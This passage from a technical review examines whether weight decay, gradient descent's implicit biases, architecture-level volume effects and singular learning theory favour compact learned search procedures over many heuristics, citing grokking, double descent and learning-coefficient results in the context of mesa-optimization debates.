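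The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, since changing λ raises or lowers the penalty on both circuits together. But it depended on a network's training history. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy on unseen problems with around 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had first learned the general solution still had that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. At intermediate sizes, a few networks settled on a mixture of both circuits. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

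Weight decay can favour either a shared search procedure or separate heuristics in the same network, with the same unused capacity, depending on the amount of data. If a task contains only a few distinct situations, weight decay favours a heuristic for each of them, much as tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a player needs no search.

### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking also occurs without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues regard as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They note that grokking takes longer without weight decay and is often much harder to produce. They guess that gradient descent is itself biased toward the general solution, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

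In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) trained transformers of various widths on division modulo 97 with almost no weight decay. They typically trained for 400,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ set to 0.00001, so a weight that received no gradient would shrink by only 0.4% over the whole run. The networks still grokked. Grokking also appeared as a function of width. For a given length of training, test loss fell as the networks got wider, rose near the size at which they could fit the training problems, and then fell again in wider networks, which had abundant room to memorize.

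*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) likewise includes runs with weight decay set to zero, to see how the weight norm changes under the optimizer alone. So weight decay speeds up the move to a shared solution in these tasks but can't be its only cause.

### Weight decay in language models

In a grokking experiment, the network trains on the same few thousand examples over and over. A large language model usually trains on each passage once, so it has less opportunity to memorize particular examples, and weight decay may have a different role.

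D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text. Weight decay lowered the final training loss. It was not preventing overfitting, because even without decay the model performed almost equally well on training text and new text. They proposed that decay helps by keeping the weights small, so that a training step of a given size changes them by a larger proportion. To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate so that its steps were as large relative to the weights as in the runs with decay. Its loss matched the loss with decay throughout training. Decay was then needed only for numerical stability, because models using a common 16-bit number format could fail late in training without it.

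If weight decay in language models is equivalent to changing the learning rate, the argument from efficient circuits is much weaker for those models. But the experiment matched loss curves, and two models with the same loss can contain different circuits. The experiment also used a small model.

Later tests on larger models give conflicting results on whether weight decay is useful. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a billion parameters did not benefit from it over a single pass through 96 billion tokens, and that they converged faster without it. *AlphaDecay* (2025) found that decay lowered error on new text at every model size tested. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a decay of 0.5 mostly did better than 0.1 in short runs but lost its advantage in the longest.

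Training length seems to explain part of the disagreement. Han and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that the best weight decay for predicting new text was between 0.5 and 1.0 when the data contained 20 tokens per parameter, but at 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 beat 0.3 and 1.0. Stronger decay steadily narrowed the gap between loss on the training text and loss on new text, so it did reduce memorization to some extent. Models trained with stronger decay also learned new tasks better afterwards, in some cases even when they started out slightly worse at predicting text.

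Most large models therefore train under some pressure against storing details of individual passages. This pressure is weak at the default weight decay setting, and a developer who wants the lowest loss from a long run has reason to keep it weak.

### A small norm and a short description

Even strong weight decay helps the compression argument only if a small norm goes with a short description. Hubinger argues in *Inductive biases stick around* that larger networks can be simpler than smaller ones. A commenter on the post holds that penalizing the squared norm makes a function smoother without shortening its description. According to the commenter, the word "simple" covers both smoothness and short description length. A function is smooth if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. A square wave isn't smooth, because it jumps between two heights, but it has a short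 description. A gently wandering random curve is smooth but takes many bits to record.

The norm is linked to smoothness because, in a network like the one in the splitting calculation, the product of the layers' norms limits how much a small change in the input can change the output. A preference for smoothness doesn't obviously favor search, since moving one wall in a maze can change the whole route. A path-finder's output may therefore jump where a set of smooth heuristics would change gradually.

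Several results support the objection. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers that reached the same weight norm and training loss but had different error rates on new images, so the norm alone didn't determine which solution a network found. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) counted the distinct linear calculations that a network applies to different inputs, which they regard as a better measure of information than the norm. During the compression phase, this count was linearly related to test loss, but the norm was not. In one network, they could also detect a switch between two general solutions from the count but not from the norm.

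*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) contains the most direct test. Abudy, Well and colleagues trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, and started some of the networks with weights that already solved the task perfectly. Training with a squared penalty on the weights (weight decay), a penalty on their absolute values, or no penalty moved these networks away from the perfect solution. Training with an objective that measured description length directly preserved it. Gradient descent with weight decay can thus lose an exact rule even when it doesn't have to find one.

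The best evidence on the other side is that weight decay lowers the rank of a network's matrices. A lower-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to specify, so it has a shorter description. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) studies attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words influence the current one. Attention multiplies pairs of weight matrices together. For a given product, the smallest squared norm the pair can have is proportional to the sum of the strengths of all the directions the product passes on. Weight decay therefore penalizes faint and strong directions equally per unit of strength, and directions that reduce the loss too little disappear altogether. Kobayashi and colleagues observed the predicted fall in rank even when models never saw the same data twice, and found that it could damage a language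 model's performance.

Han and colleagues saw much less of this effect at ordinary settings. With a weight decay of 0.1, the attention matrices of their billion-parameter models stayed close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine where to attend, but barely changed the rank of those that determine what information to pass on. Halving the rank reduces the numbers needed for one kind of matrix by about half, a much smaller reduction than replacing 100,000 heuristics with a general procedure would give. Low rank also doesn't show whether the remaining directions carry one procedure or many heuristics in superposition.

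Another difficulty is that the rank falls late. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that in grokking networks, the rank of the embedding, the table that turns input symbols into vectors, falls roughly 20,000 steps after the network starts to generalize. Low rank therefore looks more like a later simplification of the general solution than the means by which training finds it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measured description length more directly, by rounding the weights and compressing the result like a computer file. By that measure, complexity rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. The shared solution does have a shorter description on arithmetic, but this doesn't show that weight decay selects for short descriptions in general.

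*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a result about looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, when their weights have fixed precision. The smallest weight norm with which such a network can compute a function grows like K/log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. Roughly speaking, a nonzero weight can't be smaller than the spacing between allowed values, so a small norm allows only a few nonzero weights, and a short list can record them and their positions. Without a loop, every repetition of a search step needs its own copy of the weights, and each copy adds to the norm. Even in a looped network, gradient descent may not reach the smallest norm.

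## What gradient descent prefers without an explicit penalty

When networks grok without weight decay, something else in training must favor general solutions. Researchers had reason to suspect this years earlier, because large image classifiers generalize well without a weight penalty, even though they have enough parameters to memorize their training data.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network learned all of the random labels but classified only 9.78% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. The same network trained on the true labels, with no explicit regularization, classified 85.75% of new images correctly. Training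 on randomly cropped images raised this to about 89%, and weight decay made almost no difference.

Each random label carries about 3.3 bits, so the whole list takes about 166,000 bits. Based on storage capacity estimates from small language models, the list would fill between 3% and 13% of the network, so the network was heavily overparameterized by the data yardstick. Memorizing was also easy, since training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. So neither a lack of space nor the difficulty of memorizing explains why the network generalized from the true labels.

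When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the remaining pattern and memorized the exceptions. A network with spare capacity can therefore hold both a general rule and memorized exceptions, and a preference for the rule need not remove them.

### One equation with two unknowns

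Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the preference in linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and one training example with inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 2. The model fits the example whenever

2a + b = 2.

The pairs (a, b) = (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4) all satisfy 2a + b = 2, as do infinitely many others. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input, so every step changes a twice as much as b. If both weights start at zero, a always equals 2b, and the only solution with that ratio is (0.8, 0.4).

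The argument works for linear models of any size. Each update adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits every example exactly, and it is the exact fit with the smallest squared norm. In the example, the squared norm is 0.8 for (0.8, 0.4), 1 for (1, 0) and 4 for (0, 2).

The starting point matters because gradient descent never changes a − 2b in this model. From a start at (1, −2), training ends at (1.8, −1.6), which fits the example but keeps the part of the initial weights that doesn't affect the fit. Weight decay would gradually remove that part.

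A smaller norm also doesn't reliably mean a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model of this kind to images of handwritten digits, and its weights had a norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose to 390, but the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

A change in how the model stores its weights changes which solution it learns. Let a be the product of two weights and b the product of two others, so that each input passes through two layers. The model can still represent the same functions. But the gradient for each weight is now proportional to the other weight on its path, so a path grows faster the stronger it already is. If all four weights start at a small value ε and the steps are tiny, the weights on the first path grow by a factor of g² in the time that those on the second grow by g. The two products are then

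a = ε²g⁴ and b = ε²g²,

which gives b = ε√a throughout training. The smaller ε is, the less of the second input remains when the model fits the example.

| Training method | Starting value of each weight | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, gradient descent | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Two layers, gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Two layers, gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
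| Two layers, gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| One layer, Adam | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two layers, Adam | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As ε approaches zero, the two-layer model tends to (1, 0), the solution that ignores the second input. Weight decay would lead to the same solution, because the smallest squared norm of a two-layer path is proportional to the path's strength, and (1, 0) has the smallest total strength. A small starting value can therefore have the same effect as weight decay here. Both models fit the one training example, but given the new inputs 0 and 1, the one-layer model outputs 0.4 and the two-layer model outputs almost 0.

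Implicit regularization can therefore spread a solution over many components or concentrate it in a few, depending on the parameterization and the scale of the initial weights. Concentration need not favour a single general procedure over many heuristics, because the path that won in the example was the one that reduced the error fastest from the start. Heuristics that each help immediately would have this early lead over a search procedure whose parts are useless until most of them are in place.

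Adam, the usual choice for language models, reaches a third solution because it rescales each gradient, which cancels the advantage of the larger input. Both weights then move at the same speed and end at 2/3, the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. The two-layer model ends there too if all its weights start at the same value. The result is exact only because a single example keeps the two gradients in a fixed ratio. Still, this example is a reason not to assume that proofs about plain gradient descent apply to language models.

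### Large margins, low rank and gradient noise

According to the literature review in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021), gradient descent also tends toward large margins in classifiers trained with a logistic loss and toward low rank in linear networks with several layers.

Like the grokking networks, a classifier that gets every example right can still lower its loss by making its scores larger. Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 2 in favour of the right answer. If the weights grow until these scores are 10 and 20, the first example's loss is about 22,000 times the second's. Almost all of the remaining gradient then comes from the example nearest the decision boundary, and training moves the boundary away from it. In a linear classifier, this continues until the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, is as large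 as possible.

The boundary with the largest margin is also the one that gives every example a score of at least 1 with the smallest weights. The preference for large margins is therefore a form of the efficiency that Varma and colleagues used to explain grokking, and it operates without weight decay. It acts slowly because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so each additional unit of score takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. This may partly explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay.

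The preference for low rank works much like the two-layer example. When a model represents a matrix as a product of several matrices, the directions that reduce the loss fastest grow first, and the others stay near zero if the initial weights are small. In *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, Huh (2024) trained networks of different depths to imitate linear functions with ranks from 1 to 64. The shallow networks fitted the functions perfectly, but the deeper networks' training loss rose with the rank under a wide range of training settings. Huh attributes much of the preference for low rank to the deep architecture itself.

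However, a function's rank does not determine how short its description can be. Copying 64 numbers unchanged is a one-line rule whose matrix has rank 64, while a rank-1 matrix with arbitrary entries takes far more information to write down. Deep networks in Huh's experiment struggled with high-rank functions whether or not the functions had short descriptions.

Noise in the gradient may also favour smaller networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. When the weights into and out of a neuron are near zero, the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so the noise shrinks with the weights and multiplies them by random factors. If it alternately increases a weight by half and reduces it by half, the weight loses a quarter of its size every two steps, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After twenty steps, about 6% of it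 is left. With changes of 10%, it would lose only 1% every two steps.

A neuron near zero can grow only if training on the data increases its weights faster than the noise shrinks them. If the weights into and out of it reach zero, they no longer receive any gradient, and the network trains as a smaller one from then on. This shrinkage would hinder a heuristic for a rare situation, which few batches reinforce, but it would equally hinder the first fragments of a search procedure.

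Evidence from real networks is limited. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites earlier research in which large learning rates, which amplify the noise in SGD, led networks to learn low-rank features. It also cites an experiment in which gradient descent without random batches performed about as well as SGD once the researchers added explicit regularization. Noise may therefore help networks generalize, but they can also generalize without it.

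### Double descent and whether larger networks are simpler

If training favors simple solutions, adding parameters might even strengthen the case for learned search, because there would be more solutions to select from. The main evidence for this view is double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, rises near the interpolation threshold (the size at which a network can just fit its training data), and then falls again.

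OpenAI observed double descent in several types of network, including transformers, trained without early stopping or other regularization. (Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out data no longer improves.) The peak in test error was most prominent when some training labels were wrong, and was otherwise smaller and easy to miss.

The two-weight model shows how a peak can arise. Suppose the correct weights are 0.8 and 0.4, and a second example with inputs 2 and 1.1 has a target of 2.24 instead of the correct 2.04. With two weights and two equations, only the weights (−0.2, 2.4) fit both examples, so a small error in one label has moved the solution far from the correct weights. If we add a third input, which is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest norm is approximately (0.79, 0.42, 0.20). The first two weights are almost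 correct again because the third accounts for most of the label error.

OpenAI offered a similar intuition for neural networks. At the threshold there is effectively one model that fits, and forcing it to fit faulty labels destroys its overall structure. Beyond the threshold, many models fit, and SGD tends to find good ones, though OpenAI said researchers did not yet understand why.

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger uses double descent to argue that larger networks can be simpler. Networks past the interpolation threshold all fit the training data, so a better fit can't explain why larger ones do better on test data. He attributes the improvement to the implicit bias of training, which he takes to be roughly a preference for simplicity, and concludes that the larger network is simpler. By this he means that its "essential complexity" would be lower if one could ignore random noise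 in the weights, though he accepts that the noise would make its literal description longer. Since mesa-optimizers are compressed policies, he thinks the reason to expect them still applies to larger models.

The three-weight model shows a weakness in the argument. It generalizes better than the two-weight model and has a smaller squared norm (0.84 versus 5.8), but it uses three nonzero numbers instead of two, so its description isn't obviously shorter. It is simpler only in that its weights are smaller, and it does nothing like replacing many special cases with one procedure.

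Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, identify a more general gap between classical learning theory and recent explanations of deep learning. Classical theory proves that a learner generalizes reliably if it chooses from a class of models with low capacity. The recent explanations instead appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, such as its small norm or short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property to generalization.

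Hubinger reasons in the other direction, from generalization to simplicity. In a footnote, he justifies this step by Occam's razor, which he takes to mean that the hypothesis that generalizes better must be the simpler one. But if simplicity is just whatever makes networks generalize, the argument doesn't show that larger networks have shorter descriptions, as the case for search requires.

Some critics doubted that double descent is common enough to support any general conclusion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that it occurs in some settings but not that it is always present, and he distrusted conclusions as counterintuitive as "larger models are simpler". He particularly criticized an early experiment in which neural networks below the threshold started training from the final weights of smaller networks, while those above it started from scratch. When all the networks started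 from scratch, the peak was much less pronounced.

A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the effect disappears with early stopping, which they said all realistic training uses. Performance then improves steadily with size. Larger networks could still have a useful bias, but there is no longer a separate regime in which that bias must explain the whole improvement.

Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized relative to their data, which would make the behaviour of networks past the threshold irrelevant to them. Morris and colleagues' estimate that language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter supports him. This doesn't weaken the compression argument, because limited capacity puts pressure on a network to compress when it has far more data than it can store. Shah thought the case for mesa-optimization shouldn't depend on double descent,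 and he noted that humans are underparameterized in this sense and still count as mesa-optimizers.

### Sampling networks at random

Researchers can test whether the useful bias comes from gradient descent or from the architecture by fitting networks without gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called guess and check, which repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. No gradient influences the result, so any tendency to generalize must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

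On small training sets, the sampled networks achieved test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit 11 examples while failing on five others, but random sampling rarely finds such networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) likewise found that networks trained to overfit occupy a smaller volume of parameter space than networks that generalize.

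Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that a poor choice of initial weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. They trained 2,000 small image classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training examples. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for random sampling. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, while the randomly sampled networks did no better than before.

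The original weights were too large. They made the network's scores so large that the loss was already low once every example was classified correctly, so the gradients were tiny and training effectively stopped with a small margin. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly sampled networks, further training improved almost all of them. Networks that generalize as well as those found by SGD must therefore be a small fraction of the networks that fit the training data.

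Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Even the smallest could fit any labelling of the training data, so all of them were overparameterized relative to that data.

| Change to the network | Randomly sampled networks | Networks trained with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| More width | About the same test accuracy | Higher test accuracy |
| More depth | Lower test accuracy | Lower or unchanged test accuracy |

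Increasing width did not change the chance that a random network fits the data, so the typical network that fit generalized no better in a wide architecture than in a narrow one. Width helped because SGD found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Increasing depth made random networks less likely to fit the data, and those that did fit generalized worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, since deeper networks generalized worse under both SGD and random sampling. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, because deeper networks often do better with plenty of data.

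Extra width did not harm generalization, and with SGD it helped. This is only partly encouraging for learned search, because a larger margin means that the network's decisions are robust to small changes in the input, and a collection of heuristics can be as robust as a search procedure. The results on width and depth also come from very small training sets, because the expected number of guesses in guess and check grows exponentially with the number of examples. A random guess at two-class labels has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching 16 examples and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching 32.

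Pakman and colleagues avoided part of this computation with an algorithm from statistical physics. It walks randomly through the possible weight settings, steering away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. It estimates how many settings produce each combination from the corrections needed to visit all combinations equally. They applied it to networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

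This could reconcile the work of Peleg and Hein with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets and found that typical low-loss networks often generalized as well as carefully trained ones or better. In one example, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough. The networks in the study by Pakman and colleagues were still overparameterized relative to their data, since the smallest had 75,958 binary weights and the labels of 600 images contain only about 2,000 bits. Additional data therefore seems to increase the influence of the architecture's own preference, even when the network has ample capacity to memorize the data.

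### A preference built into the architecture

According to Pakman and colleagues, a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues found that the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function can fall approximately exponentially with the function's complexity, as measured by several proxies. When Mingard and colleagues moved the networks toward a "chaotic" regime, the preference for simple functions weakened and generalization got worse.

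*Neural Redshift* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the experiments of Chiang and colleagues. The guess-and-check result held when the loss function was changed, but not when the architecture was replaced with one designed to have no preference for simple functions. This dependence on architecture may explain why different training methods often agree, since they all have to work through the same architecture. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 gradient-based optimizers and two methods that don't use gradients. All the trained networks generalized far better than a linear model, with some differences among them.

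Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove how far the architecture's preference can go without help from the optimizer. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights come from a uniform random draw among all settings that fit n training examples. If a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, can represent the true function, the probability that the large one makes an error on a new input is at most roughly

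(w × d × W × D) / n,

without constants and logarithmic factors. The result depends on the smallest network that explains the data, even though the selection rule has no preference for small networks. A small solution leaves most of the large network's weights free to vary, so a vast number of settings compute it.

For a network of width W = 1,000 and depth D = 10, which has about ten million parameters, and a small one with w = 10 and d = 3, the product WDwd is 300,000. The guarantee could thus become useful with far fewer examples than parameters, though the missing factors may be large. Doubling the width W doubles the bound but roughly quadruples the number of parameters. By this measure, spare width weakens the preference for the small solution slowly, if at all, but the bound is only an upper limit and can't settle the effect of width in practice. For matrix factorization, random sampling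 provably generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found.

Madhow and Wang extend the theorem to data with some corrupted labels. Their proof adds to the small network a device that memorizes the corrupted examples, but they don't expect a randomly drawn network to contain such a device. Similarly, the theorem doesn't imply that a large network uses the small network's procedure. If a compact path-finder explains all the training mazes, the theorem implies that a typical large network that fits enough of them will solve most new mazes from the same source, but that network may find its paths differently.

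## The learning coefficient as a measure of the parameters a solution uses

An informal argument for learned search relies on the same way of counting weight settings as Madhow and Wang's theorem. In August 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that the fewer parameters a solution needs, the more are free to vary, so the solution fills more of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. He thought a search procedure with simple objectives would be much more compact than a set of rules for particular situations, so one could probably rule out a network learning the rules.

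*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from the same month, quotes Wentworth and disputes his claim. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov defended the volume argument. He grouped networks by the shortest description of their behaviour. Gradient descent starts at a random point and selects on behaviour, so he expected it to end up in the larger groups, which he took to be those with shorter descriptions. Asked about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, he said that a "short" description could still be 500 gigabytes long. A network could therefore memorize most of its training data, but each further detail would make training less likely to select it.

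The essay's author answered with a counterexample, a model consisting of a single square matrix. In general, the shortest description of such a model's behaviour is the matrix itself. Some matrices are simpler because they discard part of their input, but a random matrix almost certainly discards nothing, so the pull toward short descriptions is infinitesimal.

Volume pulls only weakly toward low-rank matrices. If a 100-by-100 matrix has rank 10, then 1,900 of its 10,000 entries determine the other 8,100, so a random matrix comes close to rank 10 only if those 8,100 entries happen to take the right values. Training data don't help much. With 60 independent training inputs, 4,000 entries remain undetermined, and a random choice among the matrices that fit the data would give them arbitrary values. Gradient descent from zero does better because it ends at the fit with the smallest norm, but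 that preference comes from the starting point, not from volume.

The counterexample is sound, but a single matrix is an unusual model because every setting of its weights computes a different function. In a network with several layers, many settings compute the same function, and some functions have many more settings than others. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which measures this difference.

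### How fast the volume shrinks

Suppose a model has one weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss is w². The loss is within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε, which is a fraction √ε of the range. This fraction is a tenth when ε is 0.01 and a hundredth when ε is 0.0001. Adding 999 weights that don't affect the loss leaves these fractions unchanged.

If the loss is instead the sum of the squares of all 1,000 weights, every weight has to be near zero and each contributes a factor of √ε, so the volume of good settings shrinks in proportion to ε⁵⁰⁰. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies that volume by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, compared with 0.71 for the model that uses only one of its weights.

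Watanabe proved that, under fairly general conditions, the volume of settings within ε of the minimum has the form

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

when ε is small. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (It has nothing to do with the strength of weight decay, for which earlier formulas used the same letter.) The constant c does not depend on ε, and m is a whole number that affects only the logarithmic factor.

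A model is regular if every setting of its weights computes a different function and every small change in the weights has a measurable effect. A regular model with d parameters has learning coefficient λ = d/2. The loss w₁² has λ = 1/2 however many unused weights the model contains. In cases like these, 2λ is the number of parameters the solution uses.

Networks also have solutions that counting used and unused weights does not describe well. If the loss is w₁² × w₂², either weight can vary freely as long as the other is zero. The coefficient is still 1/2, but m is 2, and at a tolerance of 0.0001 the good settings fill about 5.6% of the square instead of 1%. If the loss is w₁² × w₂⁴, the coefficient is 1/4, which is less than that of one ordinary parameter.

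In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined a version of λ for a single trained solution, using only the volume in a small ball around it. They informally interpret λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error. This is half a bit for a solution that uses one ordinary weight and 500 bits for one that uses 1,000.

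### Trading loss against complexity

Bayesian learning turns this volume into a preference between solutions. It begins with a probability distribution over all the settings of the weights and multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nL), where L is its average loss on n training examples. The total probability of a region around a solution then depends on how well the solution fits and how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum count for little, so the region's weight is roughly exp(−nL) × V(1/n), or exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

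F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where the logarithm is natural and L is the loss at the solution. The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and a learning coefficient of 5,000, while solution B has a loss of 0.101 and a learning coefficient of 500. A fits the data slightly better, but B uses far fewer parameters.

| Training examples | Advantage of A from lower loss | Advantage of B from lower λ | Favoured solution |
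|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 62,000 | B |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 73,000 | B |
| 82 million | 82,000 | 82,000 | neither |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 93,000 | A |

The simpler solution is favored up to about 82 million examples, after which the solution that fits better is favored. The switch is permanent because doubling the data doubles the advantage of better fit but adds only 4,500 × log 2, or about 3,100, to the advantage of simplicity. The switch would come at about 7 million examples if the gap in loss were ten times as large, and at about 930 million if the gap were a tenth as large.

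The pressure toward small coefficients therefore determines which solution is favored when two fit almost equally well. If they fit equally well, the simpler one is favored at every amount of data, and its advantage grows as data are added. But with enough data, even a small difference in fit can outweigh any difference in complexity.

The 100,000 hypothetical heuristics from the capacity calculation had 2,800 weights each, so together they have a learning coefficient of at most 140 million. A search procedure with a million weights has a coefficient of at most 500,000. If both coefficients are near these limits, the heuristics' higher coefficient adds about 4.2 billion units of free energy on the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3, or less than 0.0003 of loss per token. A search procedure that fits exactly as well as the heuristics would be overwhelmingly favored, but one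 that fits slightly worse because it can examine only a few candidates might not be.

The switch can also favour search, because search is not always the simpler solution. A few crude heuristics have a smaller coefficient than a full search procedure, and a small dataset may not justify anything better. As data accumulate, the search procedure's greater accuracy comes to outweigh its larger coefficient. Urdshals and colleagues compare this to a statistician choosing a more complex model when the data support it, except that here the choice can happen inside a single network. Earlier researchers observed changes of this kind in a toy model of superposition, with the loss falling as the coefficient rose.

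### A code that charges only for the parameters in use

The term λ log n is also a description length. Urdshals and colleagues proved this by constructing a two-part code, in which a sender transmits a model and then the data encoded using it. The sender and receiver already share the network's architecture, so the first part of the message only has to identify a function that the architecture can compute.

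To make this possible, they agree on a finite list of functions such that every function the network can compute is within a tolerance ε of one on the list. Each function on the list gets a code whose length is the logarithm of the total volume of parameter space divided by the volume of settings that compute the function to within ε. Functions that fill more of parameter space therefore have shorter codes. A finer list matches the data better but makes the codes longer, and the best compromise is a tolerance of about 1/n, because n examples are too few to distinguish functions much closer than that. The volume near the true function is then proportional to n^(−λ), so the message is about λ log n longer than an ideal encoding of the data. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

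In a regular model, this amounts to recording each weight with a precision of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits per weight with a million examples. Solution A would take about 100,000 bits and solution B about 10,000. Weights that don't affect the loss need no bits.

The learning coefficient partly answers which code to use when comparing search with heuristics. It measures compactness relative to an architecture, and a solution that is compact by this measure fills more volume by definition. Nesov's claim that shorter descriptions fill more volume is then true, but Wentworth's argument still requires search to have a short description by this measure.

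### The effect of width

Lau and colleagues note that exact values of λ are rarely available for neural networks. Miki Aoyagi's work provides them for networks that only multiply matrices together, which makes it possible to revisit the matrix counterexample. Suppose a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has H neurons in between, so that it computes the product of two matrices. If the correct product has rank r, the coefficient is

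λ = (H + r) × (400 − H − r) / 8

as long as H + r is at most 200, apart from an extra 1/8 when H + r is odd. Beyond that point, it is always 5,000.

| Neurons in the middle layer | Parameters | λ if the correct matrix has rank 10 | λ if it has rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 950 | not representable |
| 100 | 20,000 | 3,988 | 5,000 |
| 150 | 30,000 | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
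| No middle layer (a single matrix) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With ten middle neurons, the coefficient for a rank-10 matrix is half of 1,900, the number of values needed to specify it. Adding neurons raises the coefficient until it equals that of any other matrix. A second matrix creates a preference for simple functions that a single matrix lacks, but in these networks, overparameterization relative to the compact solution eliminates that solution's volume advantage. This agrees with the proof that, for matrix factorization, random sampling generalizes worse in wider networks.

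Nonlinear networks can behave differently. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, study networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs. They assume that a small network generated the data and that a larger one, with at least as many layers and neurons, learns from them. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the free energy is at most

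nS + λ log n + C,

where S is the unavoidable randomness in the data, C does not depend on n, and λ is half the number of parameters in the small network. Extra neurons and layers don't raise this λ at all.

Surplus neurons in a ReLU network can be switched off. If a neuron's input is negative for every example, its output is zero and its outgoing weights can take any value. Neurons in a purely linear network can't be switched off this way, so the weights of surplus neurons have to be small or cancel those of other neurons.

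Suppose the small network has 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output, for a total of 661 parameters. The large network has 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and about a million parameters. A regular model of that size would have a coefficient of about 506,500, but the bound for the large network is 330.5. If inputs can be arbitrarily large in any direction, each extra neuron in the first hidden layer will switch on for some of them, so its weights to the 20 useful neurons in the next layer must be close to zero. This adds 9,800 to the bound, an amount that grows linearly with the width of the first hidden layer.

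The theorem is the best evidence that adding parameters doesn't remove the volume preference, but it has limits. It gives only an upper bound on the free energy, and C can depend on the size of the network, so width may still matter at realistic amounts of data. It also requires a small network that generates the data exactly. A language model has to store many unrelated facts, so no very small network could replace it. Even when such a network exists, the bound applies equally whether that network searches or uses a few broad heuristics.

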